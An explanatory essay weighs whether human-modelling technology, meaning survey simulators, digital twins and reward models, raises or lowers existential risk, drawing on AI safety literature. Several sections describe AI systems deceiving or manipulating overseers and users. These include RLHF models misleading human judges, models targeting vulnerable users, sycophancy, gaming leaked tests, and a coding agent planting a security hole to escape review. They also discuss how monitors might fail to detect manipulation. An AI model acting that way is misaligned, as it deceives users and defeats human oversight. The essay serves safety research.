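# Can human-modelling technology be developed so that it reduces existential risk?

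## What human modelling is and what would count as a net reduction in risk

Human-modelling technology is software that predicts what people believe, want, approve of or do. Companies use it to try out products on simulated customers. Social scientists use it to screen hypotheses before paying for experiments with real participants, and AI developers use it to work out what people want from a system. Much of the current work relies on large language models, which learn to predict text by training on large amounts of human writing.

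Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how twenty-nine directions of AI research might affect the risk of human extinction. They called two of them, inferring people's beliefs and modelling human thinking, "dual use" because the same results could help an AI system assist people or deceive them. They wrote that human-modelling technology would reduce existential risk on net only if researchers "somehow" averted the dangers, but they did not settle how. Whether the technology can reduce risk depends on what counts as a human model and what counts as a reduction.

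### Three kinds of human model

A human model is any system, or part of one, that predicts what people believe, want, approve of or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use the term in a similarly broad sense, to include models that learn human values from what people say, choose or approve of, and models that imitate other aspects of human thinking. They distinguish a person's actual preferences, or what they would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving a proposal after a limited look at it. Human models in their sense capture the evaluation procedures, so a program could predict very accurately which pension reform voters will approve and still be a poor guide to which reform will benefit them.

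The definition covers only prediction. Bickley, an academic at QUT's School of Economics and Finance, cautions that predicting how people respond does not amount to understanding them. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "alienness" to describe language models that match human behaviour on the surface through mechanisms unlike human ones. Such a model may fail in situations unlike its training data. But anyone who wants to influence people can use its accurate predictions without knowing why they are accurate.

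Some human models predict how answers or choices divide across a population, but not what any one member will answer or choose. For example, the system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) estimates how groups divide over survey questions. It runs on a laptop or on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and it needs no interviews or training records of individuals. A small firm or a campaign office could afford this hardware, which affects how far anyone could restrict such models.

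Other models describe individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually and checked each simulation against that person's own answers. A simulation based on data about one real person is a digital twin.

General AI systems also acquire implicit knowledge of people that nobody designed into them. What people write depends on who they are and what they think, so a program that learns to predict human text can predict better by learning about both. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for such knowledge inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot from Meta. For each of four user traits (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status), the researchers used several thousand synthetic conversations to train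 linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from the chatbot's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the usual conclusion is that the chatbot represents the trait.

A high probe score alone does not establish that a chatbot holds a model of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until one knows how well the input text alone predicts the same trait. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including one on the demographics of a model's users, and found that some of their claims hold up while the input text itself largely explains others. Behaviour gives firmer evidence, because a change in the answers shows that the chatbot is using the information. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that language models infer a user's demographic group from hints in conversation and adapt their answers to it. The inferences are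 sometimes wrong. For example, two model families miscalculated the birth years of child users and so classed the children as teenagers.

Implicit knowledge complicates any policy on human modelling, because even a laboratory that declines to build a population simulator cannot easily train a chatbot on human text without the chatbot learning about humans. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models by default.

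### How to make a simulated respondent

Most recent population models and digital twins are built from simulated respondents, which are language models that answer as a described person would. Anthis and colleagues say the aim is to produce data that researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". Developers can make simulated respondents in two ways, or combine the two.

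Prompting leaves the language model unchanged and puts everything into the text it receives. The prompt in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows the usual steps:

1. The researchers write a short description of a survey participant from recorded attributes, such as gender, age, politics, religion, education, household income and whether the person lives in a city.
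2. They instruct the model to play that person, to answer from that person's perspective and not to hedge.
3. Where they have them, they add questions the participant answered earlier, with the answers.
4. They add the new question and record the model's reply.

Repeating this over a few thousand descriptions that together match a country's population produces a simulated opinion poll. To make a digital twin, the researcher replaces the short description with much richer material. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk with each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to current social issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers then put a person's transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt, withheld the answers they wanted to predict, and had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, imitate the person. How much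 of this material a twin needs has to be tested, so *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) sets out several versions of the persona in the prompt, including a full one, a summary, one with only demographics and an empty one.

The other way is further training, which changes the model itself. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They turned each response into a record with four parts: the person's attributes *P*, the experimental condition *c*, the outcome question *o* and the real response *r*. In one example, the person is a conservative 42-year-old Black woman with a high income who lives in a metropolitan area. The condition is a headline saying that most Americans face an insecure economic future. The question is how worried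 she is, from 1 to 7, about the stability of the US economy.

The researchers combine *P*, *c* and *o* into a prompt *q*. They then train the model *F* to lower the average penalty −log *F*(*r* | *q*), where *F*(*r* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to the response the person actually gave. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Over millions of records, the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies with which people matching each description chose each answer.

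Two women who fit the same description may answer differently, so a model given only that description can't be right about both. Kolluri and colleagues therefore care most about whether the distribution of predicted answers under each condition matches the real one. Experimenters want to know the treatment effect, which is the average difference in answers between people who received one message and people who received another. A simulation estimates this by running simulated respondents through both conditions and comparing their average answers.

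This last step connects survey research with influence, because the same procedure can test campaign messages instead of headlines. It ranks the messages by their predicted effect on a given audience before any real person has read them. However, Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

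### Existential risk, persuasion and manipulation

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define it similarly in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction because they see it as more concrete and easier to agree about. The wider definition fits human models better, since some of the outcomes people fear from manipulation would leave everyone alive but under rulers nobody could ever remove.

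Unlike an ordinary disaster, an existential catastrophe is permanent because it takes away the means of recovery. Hendrycks and Mazeika roughly express risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. A country that elects a demagogue after a dishonest campaign has suffered real harm, but it can usually cope because it still has courts, journalists and later elections.

Persuasion is changing a person's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is changing them by deceiving the person, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. Much persuasion is harmless, and some is valuable, as when a doctor uses sound evidence to talk a patient out of a dangerous treatment.

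The line between fair influence and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. In autumn 2025, the American pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people from the startup Simile to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to The Next Web's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). If such a study found that patients forget their evening dose and that a reminder at dinner time helps, sending the reminder would be fair. If it found that an invented statistic about heart attacks works better, sending that would be manipulation, even for a good cause. The borderline case is a true statement about heart attacks, chosen because the simulation predicted that it would frighten people into complying without thinking it over. The patient probably benefits, but the sender is exploiting a weakness in judgement. One useful mark of harm, from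 Critch and Krueger, is whether people will later regret the trust they gave. Many patients would not regret it, but some would resent the message once they learned how the company had chosen it.

### Routes to higher and lower risk

The most direct way human modelling could lead to catastrophe is by helping AI systems deceive the people who supervise them. Critch and Krueger point out that a system with a detailed enough model of a person could work out what that person would have to see or hear to adopt a given belief. Even a system able to deceive only a few people could do great damage if those people were its developers and it tricked them into deploying it too early. They add that human models could weaken safety testing. An independent institution might use private human models to build simulated tests for new AI systems, and if those models leaked, companies could tune their systems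 to pass the tests.

People could also do the manipulating. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "value lock-in" to describe, among other things, technology perpetuating the values of a particular powerful group. A government that could predict which citizens would resist, and what would quieten each of them, would have a new way to stay in power. Collective judgement could also break down without any such plan. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "eroded epistemics" to describe a loss of rationality caused by a flood of misinformation or by highly persuasive, manipulative AI. A society in that state would respond badly to a pandemic, an approaching war or a dangerous AI system.

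But human models could also help AI systems do what people want, because instructions leave most of what people care about unsaid. Critch and Krueger cite a boat-racing program that was trained to maximise its score and learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Value inference, which means working out what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, is meant to catch such errors before a far more powerful system makes them. Human models might also improve oversight. If developers can predict where a human reviewer will lose attention or misjudge an argument, they can add checks there.

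Human models might also prevent conflicts and policy failures unrelated to a misbehaving AI system. Critch and Krueger suggest that a system that can infer where two parties' beliefs differ could help them settle a dispute. Anthis and colleagues hope that researchers will pilot large-scale policy changes on simulated people.

### What the net effect compares

The net effect of the research is the difference between existential risk with it and without it. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of an existential catastrophe this century were 10 per cent without a research programme and 9.9 per cent with it, the net effect would be a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The programme could create a new way to manipulate people and still reduce existential risk overall, provided that it reduced other dangers by more than it added.

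Whether research reduces risk on net depends heavily on what would have happened without it. The Next Web reports that Simile raised $200 million in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million, and that it has rivals pursuing the same idea. If an academic group publishes a method that these companies would have found half a year later, it brings both the harm and the benefit forward by half a year. A method that no company has a commercial reason to develop, such as a test for manipulation of overseers, could make a larger difference with a smaller budget.

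A technology can do good or harm without changing existential risk. If simulated patients help a pharmacy get more people to take their heart medicine, that saves lives but doesn't change humanity's chance of surviving the century. Likewise, using a digital twin to rob a pensioner is a serious wrong, but it doesn't make extinction more likely. A use of the technology counts in either direction only if it affects one of the routes to a permanent loss, even indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems also depend on diffuse conditions such as safety culture, competitive pressure and the judgement of leaders.

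Critch and Krueger note that a safety technique that works on current systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. A human model that improves oversight of today's chatbots could therefore increase existential risk later if developers relied on it for systems it did not suit.

Researchers who accept all these definitions can still disagree about what to do. Kumar and Garrabrant want much more effort to go into advanced AI that works without human models, since a system that knows little about people is further from being able to manipulate them. Others argue that AI cannot be made safe unless it has good models of what people want and where their judgement fails. Some see the main benefit outside AI systems, in simulating populations so that governments can foresee conflicts and test policies before a catastrophe. Still others think researchers should develop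 the protective uses first and hold back the methods that mainly help manipulators.

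## The case for keeping human models out of advanced AI

When Kumar and Garrabrant published their essay in 2019, nearly every practical plan for making advanced AI safe relied on learning from people's approval, choices or explanations. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. They called for more work on plans without human models, but they did not consider their reasons decisive or ask anyone to abandon the other plans.

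### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason concerns how people would check such a system's work. Suppose a city wants an AGI system to design its public transport. Engineers first run the system on made-up cities, and reviewers study the designs and the supporting arguments and figures, which all look sensible. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the city should now build a real network depends partly on what the system knows about its reviewers. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows only about transport, but if it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have made the design look good to the reviewers.

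A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. They pass 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 69 per cent of the passed designs are good. Now suppose a system that models its reviewers gets 60 per cent of its bad designs past them. The reviewers pass the same 18 good designs and 48 bad ones, so only 27 per cent of the passed designs are good, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from picking designs at random.

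In general, if *p* is the share of designs that are good, *g* the pass rate for good designs and *b* the pass rate for bad ones, the chance that a passed design is good is *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*). A system that understands passengers may produce good designs more often, which could offset a higher pass rate for bad ones. With *b* at 60 per cent, *p* would have to rise from 20 to 60 per cent to bring the chance back to 69 per cent. Human modelling could therefore make up for the damage it does, but the city would struggle to find out whether it had, because reviewers would pass 66 designs in 100 if the system had become better only at pleasing them, and 78 if it had also become much better at transport.

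Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse guide to what the student knows. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may be left with a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when engineers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval in every design it makes.

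Chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) offer a partial test, because their training uses a human model. Developers fit this model, called a reward model, to people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a chatbot's answers about a long story. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41.0 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 per cent afterwards.

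Those figures look like a real case of the transport example, but the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model was never given the story, and that the chatbot was given too little of it to work out the answers to 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. They corrected these faults in a new version of the experiment and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the chatbot no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human judges. The faulty experiment still illustrates one condition under which the audit argument applies, which is that the judge cannot check the facts and so can reward only plausibility.

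Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a 2025 update that made the chatbot GPT-4o too agreeable. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably contributed. Its tests before release "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the training had partly rewarded what users liked, so asking another group of users whether they liked the result was not an independent audit.

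Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An auditor who read conversations with 20 random users from that population would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none who were vulnerable.

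### Bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. Even engineers with a correct theory of safe AI might implement it wrongly and build a system slightly different from the one they intended, so systems close to the intended design should be safe too. An error changes how a system uses its knowledge. If the system knows little about people, its mistakes are less likely to harm them in the worst ways.

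One such mistake is to encode human values wrongly. A system that runs out of control while solving puzzles might kill everyone by using up the resources they need, but one that had learned what people value and pursued the opposite might keep people alive to suffer. A small version of this error happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training an early language model, GPT-2, on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else, and wrote it fluently. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the training had finished. A model that had learned nothing about the raters' tastes could not have gone wrong in this way.

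Developers might also mistakenly build a system that works against its overseers by breaking into protected computers, hiding what it is doing or manipulating people. A good model of human psychology would help the system do all three by predicting which loopholes people overlook and how they react.

The remaining danger comes from outsiders. If a powerful system cares about human welfare, a rival could threaten to hurt people unless the system gives in. Kumar and Garrabrant attribute this danger to inadequate security. One reader of their essay replied that anyone with goals can face threats against those goals, so the danger is not really a bug. If so, better programming would not remove it.

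### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally. A study with 400,000 simulated patients, like the one CVS Health ran, would then raise a question of research ethics. If simulating a frightened patient involved any real fear, such a study could quickly cause a great deal of it.

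How likely this is depends on how the model works. A program can predict that 60 per cent of voters will reject a tax without containing anything like a voter. A digital twin that answers questions about its childhood in the first person is harder to judge, but it may work nothing like a person, given the alienness that Anthis and colleagues describe.

Asking a model whether it is conscious does not settle the question. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that disabling the safety mechanisms in language models raised the models' ratings of their own minds from 2.17 to 4.77. Amplifying an internal pattern linked to claims of consciousness had roughly twice the effect. If developers can change a model's testimony this much by adjusting its internals, neither its claims nor its denials are strong evidence. Mistreating simulated people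 would be a grave wrong if they could suffer, even if it did not affect humanity's own prospects.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a program searching for good ways to predict people may find a method that itself plans towards goals, because people make plans to reach theirs. The system would then contain a planner that its developers never intended to build, and its goals might differ from theirs. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

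### What an overseer can tell apart

In the 2019 essay, Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader said this sounded like magical thinking. A data scientist in a police department might use a simple statistical formula to predict which crimes detectives will solve. By the same logic, the formula should be dangerously close to a program that plans the perfect crime, yet nobody would stop the project for that reason.

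The objection holds against the sentence as written. The police formula is a human model because it predicts what detectives will achieve, but it only produces a number for each case and does not choose actions. Anyone can see how it works by reading its few terms.

Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a better account in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. He still thought that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but his main concern was whether an overseer could tell the difference. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons. A rule against all thought about people would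 forbid many harmless thoughts, but overseers would have a better chance of enforcing it.

The police example doesn't refute this version, because people can inspect the formula, whereas Garrabrant was talking about powerful systems that people can inspect only in part. Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He expected researchers to be able to look for signs of deception inside a system, test it with deliberately difficult cases and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. He and Garrabrant disagree mostly about how well such methods will work.

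*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* reports that disabling the models' safety mechanisms made no significant difference to their scores on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. One score fell by 1.43 percentage points and the other rose by 0.17. An overseer who measured only this ability could therefore not have told the models with safety mechanisms from those without. Some other internal sign might still distinguish them, as Shah hoped.

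### AI confined to science and engineering

If overseers can enforce only the broad rule, developers need useful tasks that a system can do without modelling people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one option called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system purely on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it never modelled anything else. Such a system might work out how proteins fold or design molecular machines, and it would be far less able to deceive people.

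The same paper concedes that a powerful enough STEM system would probably still develop aims that conflict with human interests, since control over more resources helps with almost any aim. Developers would have to prevent this, either by stopping the system from pursuing goals of its own or by keeping its goals very short-term. The author hopes this would be easier without human models. The confinement could also fail if a system that thought only about permitted problems created another system that thought about forbidden ones.

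Garrabrant's case for the idea combines three claims: that developers can build a general system of this kind, that it would be safer than the alternatives, and that it could do enough to protect the world. He gave the last claim only a small probability. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three. Garrabrant replied that even a small chance deserved attention when so few people were working on it, and that he was not satisfied with any other plan either.

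In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant gave an example of how better physics or chemistry could protect people from dangerous AI. People could use the system to develop brain-scanning technology and very powerful computers, then run detailed copies of human minds, which could work on the safety problem at great speed. He offered this as a proof of concept and said it was not what he would want to do. This approach would also bring back extremely detailed human models, along with the question of how to treat them.

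The *Overview* raises the more serious difficulty that a STEM system could not help with research on making AI do what people want, because its safety depends on never considering people. It might increase existential risk by giving the world much more powerful technology and making other advanced AI easier to build, while doing nothing to make that AI safe.

### Shah's objections

Shah's main objection is that a system without human models would be much less useful. Developers have to select the behaviour they want from all those a system could have. Each bit of information halves the options, so ten bits reduce them about a thousandfold, and complex tasks need far more than ten. Most of that information is about what people want, and a system that has it and interprets it correctly already understands people well. The case for value inference starts from the same observation. Kumar and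 Garrabrant had conceded much of this, noting that even a transport network is hard to specify without some model of its users.

Excluding human models would also make it harder to oversee how a system reasons. Developers can judge a physics system by results that don't involve people, such as whether a predicted protein shape matches the measured one. If they also judge its reasoning, their comments carry information about how people think. Shah guessed, with numbers he admitted to making up, that such comments would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but increase it by only about 1 per cent in a marketing system. Developers who want to keep that information out of a physics system would therefore have to give up correcting its reasoning, and it might learn to reason in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger but could not say whether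 it was larger or smaller than the danger from human models.

A system built without human models might still learn about people on its own. For systems somewhat more capable than people, Shah mostly accepted the safety case, because a system that wanted to turn on its makers at the right moment would have to predict them. For systems far more capable than that, he found the STEM system more frightening than one trained with human oversight. He argued that if it had goals, it would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and it could learn about people very quickly without ever having been taught to care what they wanted. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever.

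Work on dangerous biology gives some support to this objection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models learned little about the missing subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on it, but they could use the relevant information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Similarly, a STEM system with access to a search engine could look up information about its operators. It might take longer to understand what it found, since predicting people takes skill as well as facts.

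Shah concluded that plans based on human oversight were orders of magnitude more likely to work. He still saw value in steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### What is still possible

Developers of leading systems have since taken the opposite approach. These systems start by learning from enormous amounts of text, as Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They acquire implicit human models in the process. Kumar and Garrabrant had said that developers should probably decide early in a design whether to use human models. That point has passed for today's leading systems, and removing the models would require either retraining on different data or finding a way to cut them out.

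Developers might be able to filter information about people out of the training data. Rathi and Radford tried something similar with medicine, removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest models, which were small by current standards, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, they did little better than guessing. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a large system without knowledge of a particular field.

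Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove from training data than knowledge of medicine. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, and hints about human wants and beliefs are far more common than French. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded about 8 per cent of the main training documents. A filter for human psychology would have to discard most novels, news reports and letters, along with many scientific papers in which researchers argue with a rival. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people is spread through the data in the same way as these tendencies, although it is not itself a tendency.

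Imperfect filters may still be of some use. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training, which developers can later remove. In tests with biology articles from Wikipedia, it worked better than ordinary filtering when some labels were wrong. This matters for keeping out human models because no one could label every sentence that reveals something about people.

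Another way to avoid human text is to train on puzzles or data that an existing language model generates, but these might carry traces of that model. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers prompted one model to express an obsession with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common low-cost training method. If that is right, developers could avoid this effect by using a different training method.

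Keeping human approval out of the later stages of training is much easier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a method that rewards a language model when a program confirms its answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running the code it wrote. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model answers a mathematics problem many times, and its most common answer earns the reward if it can be proved correct. The model still knows about people from its earlier training, but this stage does not reward it for pleasing them, so a person who later reviews its work provides a more independent check.

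Automatic checkers also have weaknesses. A simple one may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can exploit the errors. In the transport example, a checker that wrongly accepts 10 per cent of ordinary bad designs may accept 60 per cent of those from a system that has learned which mistakes it makes.

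Some researchers would remove an AI's own goals instead of its knowledge of people. The "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would answer questions with probabilities. It could study both people and proteins, which makes it more useful than STEM AI, but overseers could no longer apply Garrabrant's simple rule of checking whether the AI was thinking about people. They would have to verify that it had no goals.

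Narrow scientific systems already exist. Shah's own example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It does valuable work without modelling what its users believe or want, and nobody has to solve the problem of human values before using it. Such programs cannot replace a general assistant, but developers can choose them for the scientific tasks they fit.

There is also a case for research on safety methods that don't rely on human models, such as containment and limits on side effects, even if most advanced AI models people. One reader of the 2019 essay argued for this with a calculation. Suppose a system has three safety measures, each with a 60 per cent chance of working in an emergency, and only one needs to work. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 94 per cent. If they all depend on the same human model and fail together,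 the chance is only 60 per cent.

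## The case that safe AI needs better models of people

Developers must assume a human model to train an AI system on people's choices or ratings. To use a thumbs-up, for example, they have to decide what it indicates about the person's wishes, and that decision is a human model even if it takes up one line of code. Shah argued that most of the information developers need is about what people want. The quality of that information is limited by the quality of the human model used to extract it.

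*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's bookings and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, so the training rewards the hack. In another example, a person with an addiction can see what the system does but judges it badly in the moment, and prefers replies that feed the addiction to replies that urge them to stop.

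Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, also describes how such errors could lead to a loss of control. Suppose reviewers reward a coding system whenever its changes to a program look good enough to release. The system learns to get changes released, whether or not they do what people want. Later, engineers give it wider permissions for an experiment and stop checking every change. If the system can plan ahead, the best way to get more changes released may be to plant a security hole that lets it release them without oversight.

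### The noisy-choice rule

The usual human model for learning from behaviour is the noisy-choice rule, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person chooses option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*βr*(*a*)), where *r*(*a*) is the option's reward, or its value to that person, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this becomes:

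*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If *β* is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either of two options. If *β* is 1, they pick an option worth one unit more 73 per cent of the time, and if *β* is 10, they almost always pick it. A learning system looks for the rewards that, under this rule, make the observed choices most probable. Reward models for chatbots commonly use the same rule to learn from people's comparisons of two answers.

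The rule allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value grows, but many real mistakes are systematic. Suppose a woman decides each night whether to watch another episode of a series or go to bed. The episode is worth 3 units to her and the sleep 4, but the benefit of sleep comes the next day, and when choosing she counts later benefits at half their value. She therefore compares 3 with 2 and, with *β* at 1, watches the episode on 73 per cent of nights. From these choices, a system using the noisy-choice rule infers that the episode is worth one unit more to her than the sleep, when it is worth one unit less, and data from more nights only makes it more confident in that conclusion.

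If she decides in the morning, however, both benefits lie in the future, so she halves both, compares 1.5 with 2, and chooses the episode only 38 per cent of the time. No single difference in value fits both sets of choices under the noisy-choice rule. A system that accounts for her halving of later benefits can recover the true values of 3 and 4 from the two sets together.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to test how much such errors matter. In one grid world, a simulated person who could plan at most four steps ahead headed for a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to figure in the plan. A system that assumed noisy choice, with *β* at 10, took this as evidence that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one. Across randomly generated environments and a driving task, assuming the wrong human model did far more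 harm than the irrationality itself. When the system had the right model, some kinds of irrationality made people's wishes easier to infer.

### Why more behaviour does not settle what people want

A system could try to learn people's errors as well as their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They give the system the best possible conditions by supposing that it already knows what the person will do in every situation. They call this behaviour *π* and treat it as the product of a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions: *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any *R* at all, some planner produces the same behaviour. The woman's evenings fit at least four readings:

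| Reading | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Sleep more than the episode | She counts later benefits at half |
| Perfectly rational | Exactly what she does at each moment | She picks what she wants most |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | She follows fixed habits |
| Perverse | The opposite of what she does | She picks what she wants least |

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that predicts the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. The indifferent reading needs hardly anything more, since its planner carries out *π* whatever the rewards are. The rational reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever action *π* takes and 0 to everything else, which also adds only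 a line or two of code. The short-sighted reading has to specify how strong the bias is and when it applies, and real biases involve many such details. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the readings that nobody believes. It also fails to distinguish any reading from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always acts against those wants, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs. A system that settled on the mirror image would pursue the reverse of human values, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did after the sign error in 2019.

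Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd readings are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They offer only qualitative reasons for thinking the sensible reading is more complex, so this step of the argument is informal. The mirror-image result does not depend on it.

Their result implies that making human models more accurate does not, by itself, solve value inference. A digital twin that predicted all of the woman's choices would not rule out any of the four readings.

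### Assumptions that separate wants from errors

People work out what others want every day, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not learned by observation, about what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake. Developers can give a system such assumptions.

One option is to specify the form of the error. Researchers have built systems that infer a person's short-sightedness and preferences together by assuming that the person discounts the future in a particular way. This works for the woman at bedtime if her morning choices represent her real wishes. A friend who thinks she is too strict with herself in the mornings could accept the same data and reach the opposite conclusion.

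It is harder to leave the form of the error open. Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Asking people about their biases is of limited help, because the values they report change with details as small as the order of the questions.

Another option is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls his bet, which could mean that she wants his money or that she wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are below half, she wants to flatter him. An observer can therefore infer her motive from her decision procedure,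 provided that the observer knows what each part of it means. That is easy enough in a program with helpful labels and very hard in a brain.

### How accurate the human model has to be

Even with suitable assumptions, no human model will be exact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the human model affect the reward a system infers. They measured error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

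Hong and colleagues' discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However small the model's error, a person might exist whose behaviour fits the data but leads the system to a squared error in the reward of more than half the largest possible value. They prove this by constructing such a person, changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. They consider such a case unlikely in practice.

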